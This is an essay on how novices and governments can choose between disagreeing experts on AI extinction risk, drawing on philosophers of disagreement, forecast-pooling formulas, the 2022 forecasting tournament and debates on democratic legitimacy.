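Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how seriously to take someone who disagrees with you. David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends Independence, the principle that when you assess that person's opinion about a claim, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own view of it. The principle is meant to prevent people from reasoning "the claim is true, so she is wrong, so I can ignore her". Anyone could use that reasoning to dismiss a whole field of people he admits are experts.

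Under Independence, people can't use their own conclusion, or their reasons for it, to judge the expertise of those who disagree. An AI risk specialist can't dismiss superforecasters for being unmoved by an argument that her own estimate depends on, and a superforecaster whose low estimate comes from base rates can't dismiss the specialists for neglecting base rates.

In Christensen's main example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each should now think the other's answer about as likely as their own. But suppose one of them had checked the sum repeatedly on paper and with a calculator, and the other claimed to have done the same. Two people who had both been that careful would almost never sincerely announce different answers, so one of them is probably joking, lying or badly confused. Each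 can rule this out more easily for themselves than for the other, so each can reasonably stay confident. This reasoning satisfies Independence because it doesn't use either answer, and the friends could have worked it out before they saw the bill.

An outsider can't use this reasoning because she has no inside knowledge of either person. Christensen's almanac example shows the same limit. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. If my almanac disagrees with a stranger's on 17 facts in a row, one of the two is almost certainly a dud. If I have special reason to trust mine, I can conclude that his is the dud. Someone who owns neither learns only that one of them is a dud. The groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed about AI, nuclear war and pathogens, which suggests that at least one group has a general fault in judging such risks, but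 a novice can't tell from this which one.

#### When the dispute covers almost everything

Independence may leave people too little evidence to judge each other's reliability if they disagree about enough things. Christensen describes the philosopher Adam Elga's example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related moral, religious and factual questions. Elga suggests that once Ann sets all of this aside, there is no fact of the matter about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Christensen is less sure, because Ann may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. But he agrees that the pressure on Ann to change her mind weakens as their disagreement widens.

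Christensen compares two rules for responding to disagreement. Under the stricter rule, you must move towards the other person's view unless you have independent reason to think yourself more reliable. Christensen rejects this because of cases like a man in a foil hat who insists that nearly everyone is deluded. The man disputes so much that you have no independent reason left for dismissing him, so you would have to doubt almost everything. Christensen prefers a milder rule, under which you move only as far as you have good independent reason to think the other person as reliable as you are.

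The AI dispute is somewhere between the restaurant bill and abortion cases. The groups disagree about how far to trust theoretical arguments and how quickly the world changes, but each can see that the other is intelligent, well informed and about equally accurate on the tournament's resolved questions. Under the milder rule, that gives each group a fairly strong reason to take the other seriously, but it gives a novice no reason to prefer either. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's principle and defends a revised version, but even a better principle of this kind would only rule out bad reasons for choosing a group.

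#### Does the original evidence still count?

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that this approach pays too much attention to what people believe and too little to the evidence. In an example that Christensen discusses, two equally reliable people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One says 20% and the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, even though only one of them had read the evidence correctly. In a second example, the evidence again supports 20%, but the two people say 70% and 90%. They compromise on 80%, and Kelly doubts that "rational belief is so easy to come by".

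Christensen replies that someone can respond correctly to a colleague's disagreement and still be unreasonable overall, because they initially misread the evidence. He also accepts that a third person who read the evidence correctly, and then heard estimates of 20% and 80% from equally reliable colleagues, should end up below 50%.

Kelly is right that the evidence about AI still matters when experts disagree about it. One of the groups may have read it correctly and be entitled to stand firm, but both think they have, and a novice can't read the evidence well enough to tell which has. His point is more useful to partly informed people. An official who has spent years on arms control, for example, can use her own judgement about how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, even if she has to take other people's word for how likely such an AI is.

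### What weather forecasters have

The dilemma doesn't arise when choosing a weather forecaster. Everyone can agree on whether it rained, and a forecaster's record is obviously relevant because predicting tomorrow's rain is the same task. The evidence also builds up fast. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain every day for a month, another gives 50%, and it rains on 21 of the 30 days, the record favours the first by about 12 to 1. By contrast, if humanity survives until 2100, that would barely favour one of the tournament's median forecasts of AI extinction over the other.

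In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if ordinary people can see whether its experts succeed, as they can in weather forecasting. In a "subtle" field, only experts can tell good work from bad. Novices can sometimes check a subtle field through an obvious one that depends on it. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts. His likeliest examples are morality and art, and he doesn't discuss AI.

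Forecasting AI extinction is certainly subtle. It is less clear that it is isolated, because AI risk specialists draw on machine learning, which visibly works. But that success doesn't test their extinction forecasts. The reactors are evidence for particle physics because they would fail if the physics were badly wrong, whereas machine learning systems would work just as well if the chance of extinction were 0.3% instead of 3%. Even a successful safety method provides limited evidence. Levy gives the example of a driver who can tell that her new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, people can see that a safety method prevents bad behaviour in today's models without learning how likely a catastrophe was.

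Isolation is a matter of degree, and Nguyen uses "cognitive swamp" for fields where outside checks exist but are hard to use. That term seems to fit AI catastrophe better, since people can check forecasts of capabilities and accidents, but those forecasts cover only some of the steps that could lead to extinction. Weather forecasting has a milder version of this problem, since a good record on daily rain is weaker evidence of skill at predicting a once-in-a-century flood. It is milder because forecasters can study earlier floods.

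Nguyen also says that a person choosing an adviser can recognise a better judge by noticing that a friend keeps raising considerations she had missed and later accepts. To settle a dispute, however, a society needs a generally accepted way of identifying experts, which he calls a public licence. He argues that this is impossible on a cognitive island as long as people there disagree substantially, because those with different views will choose different experts.

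Private judgement has its own danger, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. If someone starts with poor judgement, she will probably choose advisers who share her mistakes, and they will make her more confident in those mistakes. A novice who leans slightly towards alarm or calm could end up convinced without being lazy or dishonest. Listening to everybody equally may not help. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this worked only when people's confidence matched their accuracy. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

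### Experts as authorities and as advisers

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two ways disagreement threatens expertise. First, if experts must have knowledge, and disagreement between equally good judges destroys knowledge, then a sufficiently divided field has no experts. Lackey suggests that this threat may be avoidable. One side of a dispute could be reliable even if nobody on it has knowledge, just as a doctor who is too modest to believe her own diagnoses could still give patients reliable ones. The second threat, which is more serious for AI, is that outsiders may be unable to identify the reliable side.

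How much this matters depends on what people want experts for. Some philosophers think we should treat an expert as an authority whose word replaces our own reasons. One argument for this comes from experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, which would make them right on 62.5% of flashes (0.75² + 0.25²). The supposed lesson is that once you have found a better judge, you should follow her every time instead of mixing in your own guesses.

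Lackey rejects the conclusion, partly because if an authority's word replaces all other reasons, people have no way to compare two authorities who disagree. She would rather treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is weighed alongside other evidence. A novice who can't tell which expert is right can then still judge how clearly each one explains the issue and how well each answers the novice's questions.

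This is a better way to use experts on AI, but it doesn't identify the more accurate ones. Grundmann points out that people have successfully taught astrology and phrenology, and that a quack may perform as well in debate as an expert. A clear and patient adviser will help a minister understand the dispute whether or not the adviser's own estimate is accurate.

### What each test takes for granted

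The table applies the dilemma to each of the five main tests.

| Test | What it assumes | Who would reject that | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The people who award them can recognise good judgement about AI catastrophe | Groups that don't hold them, such as superforecasters in the case of computer science prizes | Only on nearer questions, by comparing people with and without the credential |
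| Numbers | Experts reached their views separately, and the count includes the right people | Whichever side is outnumbered | Shared errors on resolved questions would show whether views are separate, but not whom to count |
| Bias | Interests distort one group's estimates more than the other's | The group under suspicion | Partly, by comparing people with and without a stake, though this wouldn't show who is mistaken |
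| Records | Skill on questions with known answers carries over to AI catastrophe | AI specialists if the questions are about elections, superforecasters if they are about AI benchmarks | For longer periods and rarer events, but not for extinction itself |
| Argument | People who argue better know more, and novices can tell who argues better | Whoever loses the debate, and anyone who distrusts theoretical arguments | Partly, by seeing whether debate winners also make better forecasts |

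None of the five tests ranks experts neutrally, but some require smaller assumptions than others. The assumption behind track records is probably the easiest to narrow. Researchers can measure how quickly forecasting skill declines as questions become longer-range and events become rarer. Someone would still have to guess how much skill remains for an event that has never happened, but the guess would be better informed.

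Grundmann thinks novices can avoid the circularity in counting experts by starting from science as an institution. When science works properly, it selects trained people, lets them compete openly and rewards rigour, so novices can provisionally treat its members as experts and follow their consensus. This is good advice about climate change, but machine learning researchers are divided on AI catastrophe, so there is no consensus to follow. The rule would also exclude most superforecasters before anyone had compared their judgement with the scientists'.

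### Should novices stop trying?

Levy concludes that novices should give up trying to rank rival experts. He compares the attempt to what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgement on another. Someone who understands how viruses evolve, for example, may not be competent to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices can hardly do better. To decide whether scientists depend on each other too much, for instance, a novice would need to know how much dependence is normal in their field.

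He accepts that people use Goldman's tests, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, and someone who distrusts it will look for credentials elsewhere. People who reject climate science may check credentials as carefully as anyone, but they rely on institutions that don't deserve their trust. On this view, the tests work only for people who already trust the right sources.

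This explains some of the difficulty with AI, where even trusting respectable institutions doesn't settle which experts to believe. Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk, and both have won the Turing Award. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise publishes the estimates of both tournament groups.

Levy's argument is less convincing as a reason to stop looking for better tests. He says that if track records could settle a persistent dispute, people would usually have used them already. That is plausible for climate change, which scientists have studied for decades, but much of the relevant evidence on AI doesn't exist yet. He also sets a high standard by asking for tests that could show that one novice is trusting well and another badly. Evidence of 1.6 to 1 doesn't meet that standard, but it could still improve a decision.

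Levy's alternative is to change people's surroundings so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely. As trade between strangers grew, institutions such as trade associations and stock exchanges helped buyers and sellers know whom to trust, and he wants something similar for knowledge. But traders could find out who had failed to pay, whereas anyone designing such an institution for AI risk would first have to decide which forecasters it should vouch for.

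### Agreeing on a test before seeing the results

AI specialists and superforecasters could agree on a test of expertise before anyone knows which group it favours. The friends in the restaurant could likewise have agreed on how to treat a disagreement before either did the sum.

Deciding in advance how much each question counts would stop people from choosing a test because they like its result. Now that the first tournament questions have resolved, an AI specialist can point to the four questions on AI, and a superforecaster can point to the near tie overall. Both choices are defensible, but nobody knows whether either person would have made the same choice if the results had been reversed. If the groups had fixed the weights in 2022, they would have found it much harder to change their minds about which questions mattered.

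Agreeing on a test in advance is less useful if everyone can guess the result. AI specialists would be unwise to accept a test based on elections, for example, because they could expect to lose. The groups could look for questions on which neither side is the clear favourite, but such questions might still not measure expertise, since neither side is the favourite at guessing a coin toss either.

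Agreeing on a test in advance therefore reduces circularity without removing it. It prevents people from tailoring the test to the result, but they still have to assume that the test is relevant. If both groups sincerely make that assumption, neither can later complain that the other imposed it, though people outside the agreement could still complain that it was imposed on them.

### Disqualifying people without ranking the rest

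Some tests need no assumptions about AI. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance of AI extinction by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Worried people, sceptics and the undecided can accept this.

Tests of honesty are nearly as neutral. Grundmann lists warning signs such as fraudulent methods, misrepresenting opponents, selecting only favourable evidence and avoiding peer review. Lackey's work suggests another warning sign. She describes a cancer specialist who gives a patient a colleague's diagnosis without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but the specialist can't answer questions about it, and Lackey argues this makes her unfit to assert it as an expert. By the same standard, a person who repeats a colleague's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe and can't explain it shouldn't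 count as a separate expert, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.1%.

Tests like these remove the circularity, but they can't identify the best judges. As Grundmann says, people who aren't experts can also be honest and unbiased. Many careful people on both sides would pass and still disagree. A forecaster who fails the consistency test may also have a more accurate estimate than one who passes.

A disqualifying test can also become a hidden ranking. Excluding everyone unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence" would have removed most respondents in Field's survey of AI researchers, and excluding everyone without a scored forecasting record would remove most AI risk specialists. A test that removes mostly one side can still be fair, since that side could have more careless people, but whoever proposes it should be able to justify it without mentioning AI risk.

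The 2022 medians are worth recalculating without the inconsistent forecasts. If the gap narrowed, that would suggest that careless answers had exaggerated it. If it stayed the same, those inconsistencies would not explain it.

### Accepting a test that could help the other side

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement because it harms the person who made it. A similar idea could help with tests of expertise. Suppose a superforecaster thinks AI specialists have a good chance of beating her on questions about AI accidents, but still agrees that those questions are relevant. Her low estimate of the risk doesn't explain why she agreed. The same reasoning applies to an AI specialist who accepts that a record in geopolitics is relevant to containing an AI. A test that each side accepts even though it may favor the other is not circular, because people with opposite views accept it, although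 both sides could be wrong about its relevance.

Agreeing that a test result would change your mind concedes little if you think that result is very unlikely. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold if the answer to the METR question was yes, but gave that only a 1% chance. Organisers should therefore ask people to forecast the result of a test as well as whether they would accept it.

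Consistency also limits how much a person can concede before a test, because her current estimate must already allow for the possible results. A superforecaster who puts the risk of AI extinction at 0.38% and promises to adopt the specialists' 3% if they win the test can give them at most a 13% chance of winning (0.38/3).

She could accept a test with smaller stakes without contradicting herself. For example, she might expect to move to 0.6% if the specialists win and 0.16% if they lose, with an even chance of each. If later tests moved her estimate by similar proportions, the specialists would have to win about five in a row to bring her to 3%.

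## What can be decided if no group can be singled out?

Tests of this kind will take years, and governments are already deciding what to do about AI. An official who can't tell which group to trust could combine the groups' estimates into one number, which forecasters call pooling, or could look for decisions where the best choice is the same whichever group is right.

### Averaging the estimates

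The simplest pooling formula is the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. For the 2022 tournament's medians for AI extinction by 2100, it gives:

(3% + 0.38%) / 2 = 1.69%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). To pool two estimates, multiply their odds, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability:

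√(0.0309 × 0.0038) ≈ 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.07%

| Estimates, with equal weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% (extinction, 2022 tournament) | 1.69% | 1.07% | 1.6 |
| 20% and 0.12% (existential catastrophe, 2023 study) | 10.06% | 1.70% | 5.9 |
| 20% and 0.0012% (invented) | 10.00% | 0.17% | 58 |

The last row shows why the formulas' results diverge as disagreement grows. Dividing the lower estimate by 100 hardly changes the arithmetic mean, which is always at least half the higher estimate, but it divides the geometric mean by about 10. For small probabilities, if one estimate is r times the other, the arithmetic mean is about (√r + 1/√r)/2 times the geometric mean.

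Which formula to use depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the ordinary rules of probability give the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean, 3.2%, is too low in that case. The error can be much larger. Suppose one engineer says a balcony has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in ten billion. The geometric mean is about 1 in 100,000, but if each engineer is equally likely to be the one who is right, the chance of collapse is about 25%, which is far too high to use the balcony.

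The geometric mean has a different advantage in that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both of the tournament's groups accept that a new finding is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. The geometric pool rises to 9.8% whether the official updates each estimate before pooling or pools first and then updates. The arithmetic mean gives 13.6% if the official updates first and 14.7% if the official pools first. But the geometric mean's consistency comes from keeping the groups' weights fixed, even if one group predicted the finding and the other was surprised by it.

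On forecasting questions with known answers, the geometric mean has generally been somewhat more accurate than the arithmetic mean. It makes most sense when experts share a view of how the world works and disagree because each has seen only part of the evidence. The groups in the AI dispute seem to hold different views of how the world works, and someone who thinks one of those views is roughly right should probably use the arithmetic mean.

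Using either formula still involves choosing experts. Weighting the two groups equally gives each of the 29 AI domain experts about three times the influence of each of the 88 superforecasters. If every person counted equally, and everyone had given their group's median, the arithmetic mean would be 1.03% instead of 1.69%. Weights based on test questions would depend on which questions the analyst picked.

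The list of groups matters as much as the weights. Suppose the organisers had divided the AI experts into academics and staff of non-profits, and each group had a median of 3%. The arithmetic mean of the three groups would be 2.13%, even though no forecast had changed.

### Reporting a range

An official could report the whole range of estimates, including the spread within each group, instead of combining them. This is more honest about the disagreement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

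However, a range may not show which policy is best. The following table uses invented policies and counts only the eight billion people alive today. It gives each policy's harm as an equivalent number of deaths. A pause in AI development, for example, might do harm by delaying new medicines. A policy is worth having if the risk of extinction is greater than the policy's harm divided by the number of deaths it would prevent if extinction were otherwise certain.

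| Policy | Share of the risk it removes | Cost in equivalent deaths | Worth having if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of AI accidents | 1% | 8,000 | 0.01% |
| A long pause | 10% | 10 million | 1.25% |
| A permanent ban | 50% | 200 million | 5% |

If the risk is between 0.1% and 20%, compulsory reporting is worth having across the whole range. The pause and the ban are mistakes at the low end but well worthwhile at the high end. Pooling the estimates would give an answer, but it would depend on the choice of averaging formula, which few voters know about. The pause is justified at the tournament's arithmetic mean of 1.69% but not at its geometric mean of 1.07%.

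An official who acts on the highest estimate to be safe, as some people would, lets the most worried person on the list decide. Acting on the lowest lets the least worried person decide. Either way, the official still has to choose who belongs on the list, including whether to add someone who gives 90% and asks to join.

### Where the choice of experts makes little difference

Both of the tournament's groups gave AI the largest share of any extra money and researchers, despite their different probabilities. The organisers also asked, before and after the tournament, how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. Both groups put AI first both times, except that after the tournament superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

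That exception fits their forecasts. Superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). The agreement also covers only how to divide a fixed sum, and people can agree on AI's share without agreeing that the sum should be larger.

Some sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration went further. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one saying "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying to differ from the response to a 25% chance. These remarks show that a low estimate needn't mean indifference, but the second is hard to accept literally, because in the invented example a long pause would be a mistake at 1% and clearly worthwhile at 25%. The median sceptic's estimate was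 also only 0.12%, and someone alarmed by a 1% risk may not be alarmed by one about an eighth as large.

Better evidence of agreement comes from people who have argued publicly about AI policy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon far surpasses people. The two sides met to look for their disagreements about the next few years and were surprised by how few they found. They published the results in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025).

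Their long-term expectations remained very different. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do was 2030, and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Even so, both sides supported:

- research on making AI systems reliably follow human values, and on controlling systems that don't
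- keeping current AI systems from having autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions
- requiring the leading developers to disclose their safety measures, with regular checks by independent auditors
- stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers
- more technical expertise in government, partly so that officials would notice if a company's AI were rapidly improving itself in secret

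People can support these measures without choosing between the groups' estimates. The measures cost little compared with a pause, most would also help with ordinary AI accidents, and several would produce evidence about the dispute. However, the agreement is only about starting them, and the right scale still depends on the probability of extinction. If safety research would remove a fixed share of the risk, someone who puts extinction at 3% should be willing to pay about eight times as much for it as someone who puts it at 0.38%.

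The case for pauses and bans depends much more heavily on the estimate because their downsides are so large. The two sides disagree even about whether some other policies would help or harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss open models, which anyone can download and run. If AI is a normal technology, open models spread power and help defenders prepare for attacks. If uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, open models could leave no one able to contain it. A compromise between restricting open models and promoting them might fail to satisfy either side or protect against either danger.

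Agreement between the camps also doesn't guarantee that the government will act. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research, although both camps wanted all three. They blame the government's difficulty with ordinary lawmaking. If they are right, deciding which experts to believe wouldn't have been enough to get these measures passed.

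### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of extinction probabilities, pooled or not, in public policy. They argue that a government must not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a probability cannot justify a restriction unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

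Insurers can explain their estimates by pointing to past accidents involving similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no similar past cases. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster with no past cases to study might still have a reliable theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that devastated civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and no theory predicts either as reliably.

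That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a good track record might support. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a number below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better. Under the Brier score, each would need about a trillion.

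Those totals are so large partly because the forecasters in the example differ on only one question in a hundred and answer different questions, so luck hides most of the difference. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough under either scoring rule. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their objection about similarity is harder to answer, since the thousand questions would have to be about coups and bank failures.

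They also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are drawn to the subject. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict others' freedom. That may be a fair rule for a legislature, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how large the risk is.

#### Replies

Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, replied that the uncertainty also applies to the essay's own policy advice. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

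This is a strong reply. A government that doesn't restrict AI is also acting on a view about the danger, and its citizens have to live with the result. *Radical Optionality* (2026) warns that governments are tempted to delay when experts disagree, and that delay has its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a free society treats restrictions differently from inaction, but that is a claim about political morality and doesn't depend on how reliable the forecasts are.

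Defenders of forecasting also argue that people who avoid numbers are still making estimates. "Negligible" is an estimate, but readers can't tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers can be misunderstood too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. But the number let others see that her idea of optimism was unusual.

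A series of forecasts can be informative even if no single one is reliable. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of geopolitical events and of milestones in AI, so the example doesn't refute them. But it does suggest a use for extinction forecasts that avoids most of their criticism. If the same people's estimates rose sharply after an incident, officials should find out why.

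#### Later statements

*AI as Normal Technology* extends the argument from the probability of catastrophe to the effects of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even if everyone agreed on the risk, cost-benefit analysis would fail because nobody knows whether restricting access to AI would make catastrophe more or less likely. They propose that governments look for policies that people with different values can accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

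Their own support for open models fits poorly with the second requirement. They admit that such models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But changing course would only stop future releases, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The *AI 2027* team's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), describes the main disagreement as one between paradigms. The team expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make any list of AI's limitations obsolete. On that view, the lack of similar past cases is not reassuring, because one should expect it just before something unprecedented.

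In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that having AI companies submit models for evaluation before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call US controls on chip exports a modest intervention. But they want stronger justification for measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what others do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also argue that limiting access to powerful AI would gain only a few months, because open models trail the best closed ones by about that much. That argument doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, so evidence about how fast models spread could settle it even if the forecasters never agree.

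### Deferring as an individual

Private citizens face a smaller version of the official's problem. Suppose a programmer has read the arguments and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. She then learns that the tournament's two medians average 1.69%. One rule is to adopt the experts' weighted view as her own. Another is to keep her estimate and tell people what it is, but act on the weighted view.

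Gregory Lewis defended a strong version of the first rule in a 2018 debate on deference with Oliver Habryka at an effective altruism conference. He gave the example that if none of your neighbours has put their bins out, you have probably got the wrong day. He thinks people should adopt the view an idealised consensus of experts would hold, giving their own impression no more weight than that of any other equally informed person. The programmer would therefore give their own impression almost no weight.

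Habryka agreed with much of this in principle but thought that people who tried it would have trouble deciding who the experts were and might fail to notice when they had become experts themselves. They could also start an information cascade, in which everyone follows everyone else.

The second rule deals with the cascade. If ten people with very different estimates all adopted the average and reported it as their own, a newcomer would hear 1.69% from all ten and mistake this for strong agreement. Under the second rule, she would hear the ten original estimates and see how far apart they were.

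People can act on an estimate they don't believe, just as committee members carry out decisions they voted against. The case for doing so is strongest when one person's action affects everybody. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and acting on a shared estimate is one remedy.

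The case for acting on the shared estimate is weaker for private choices. If the programmer leaves her job to work on AI safety and the danger turns out to be small, she bears most of the loss herself. Society also benefits when a few people investigate possibilities that the majority thinks unlikely. She could reasonably act on her own estimate of 20% when choosing a career and on the shared estimate when deciding whether to release a model.

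Both rules require a shared estimate, which requires a list of experts. Lewis acknowledged that people can pick the list to get the answer they want, and gave the existence of God as an example. Theologians believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. Even people who favour deferring to experts can disagree about which ones. Habryka said that on whether cold fusion is possible, he might trust a superforecaster who had studied the question for a week over an average physicist. Lewis generally put more weight on specialised knowledge.

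The programmer could easily do the same with AI, counting only safety specialists to stay worried or only superforecasters to feel reassured. Choosing the groups and the formula before looking up the estimates would make this harder. If she already knows the estimates, she can work out the answer with several different lists of experts and see whether her decision changes.

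## Who may choose the experts on behalf of everyone?

The programmer can choose whichever experts she likes when only her own career depends on the choice. But a government that bans an AI model imposes its choice of experts on everyone, and it can fine or imprison those who disobey. People who trust different experts are entitled to ask why the opinion of the government's experts should bind them, and "because the experts are right" may not be a good enough answer, even if it is true.

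### Being right and being in charge

Estlund calls the step from "she knows best" to "she should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. His reply is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to command them must come from something else. Estlund denies that expertise is enough.

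Estlund instead proposes a "qualified acceptability requirement". The state may use force to carry out a decision only if it has a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so the justification doesn't have to be acceptable to someone who thinks his own race should rule the others. But many mistaken views do qualify. Even if the Pope knew God's will, a state couldn't use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund says that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" doesn't improve the argument.

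Estlund doesn't say exactly where qualified opinion ends, but this hardly matters for AI, because any sensible boundary would include both the worried specialists and the sceptical superforecasters. Suppose a law gave AI specialists a veto over new models because they understand the danger best. Superforecasters could reasonably reject that reason, and AI specialists could do the same if a law gave superforecasters the veto. Estlund's objection usually relies on ordinary citizens who doubt the experts, but on AI many of the doubters are experts themselves.

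Majority rule also forces decisions on people who reject them, so it may seem to fail the same requirement. Estlund replies that a voter who loses one vote may win the next, whereas unequal voting power formally and permanently places some people under the rule of others. That extra subordination needs its own justification, and if none is acceptable to all qualified views, people keep equal votes.

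Mulligan argues that objections of this kind would also be fatal to democracy and every other plausible political system. The AI dispute gives him some support, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could reasonably object to leaving the matter to voters who have never thought about it. Estlund can answer that an elected legislature can still regulate AI companies when everyone has an equal vote. But he accepts that the legislature may decide less wisely than the right experts would have. He claims only that democracy does better than chance, and better than any other system acceptable to all qualified views. Accepting less wise decisions for the sake of legitimacy could do great harm when the possible mistake is human extinction.

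### Brennan's replies

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, accepts the acceptability requirement and grants for the sake of argument that a voting exam would violate it. But he argues that universal suffrage violates a more important requirement, his competence principle, which says that it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions that are made incompetently or by incompetent people. The principle concerns how people decide, not whether they get the answer right. Brennan imagines a doctor who prescribes a drug because a witchdoctor read its name in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs the patient even if it happens to be the right drug.

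He also points out that democracies already exclude some people and defer to others on grounds of competence. Judges need law degrees, not just anyone can join the police or run the central bank, and children can't vote. Voting ages fail Estlund's requirement as well, because a well-informed seventeen-year-old could reasonably object to being excluded when ignorant adults aren't. Yet few people regard this as a terrible injustice. Brennan thinks a properly run voting exam would be about as unjust as a voting age. He thinks universal suffrage is more like enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent, so if we have to choose between it and the exam, we should choose the exam.

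This argument works fairly well for exams in basic political knowledge, but less well for choosing experts on AI. A rule for choosing experts might settle the dispute about AI without anybody noticing, whereas the voting age doesn't settle a dispute in which seventeen-year-olds are one side. Suppose a council of 15 can veto AI projects, and each member votes for a veto if they put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 above 1%. Suppose also that every member holds the median view of their group in the 2022 tournament, which was 3% for AI domain experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The council would veto every project if it had eight domain experts and seven superforecasters, but none if it had seven domain experts and eight superforecasters, so whoever fills the last seat would decide the policy.

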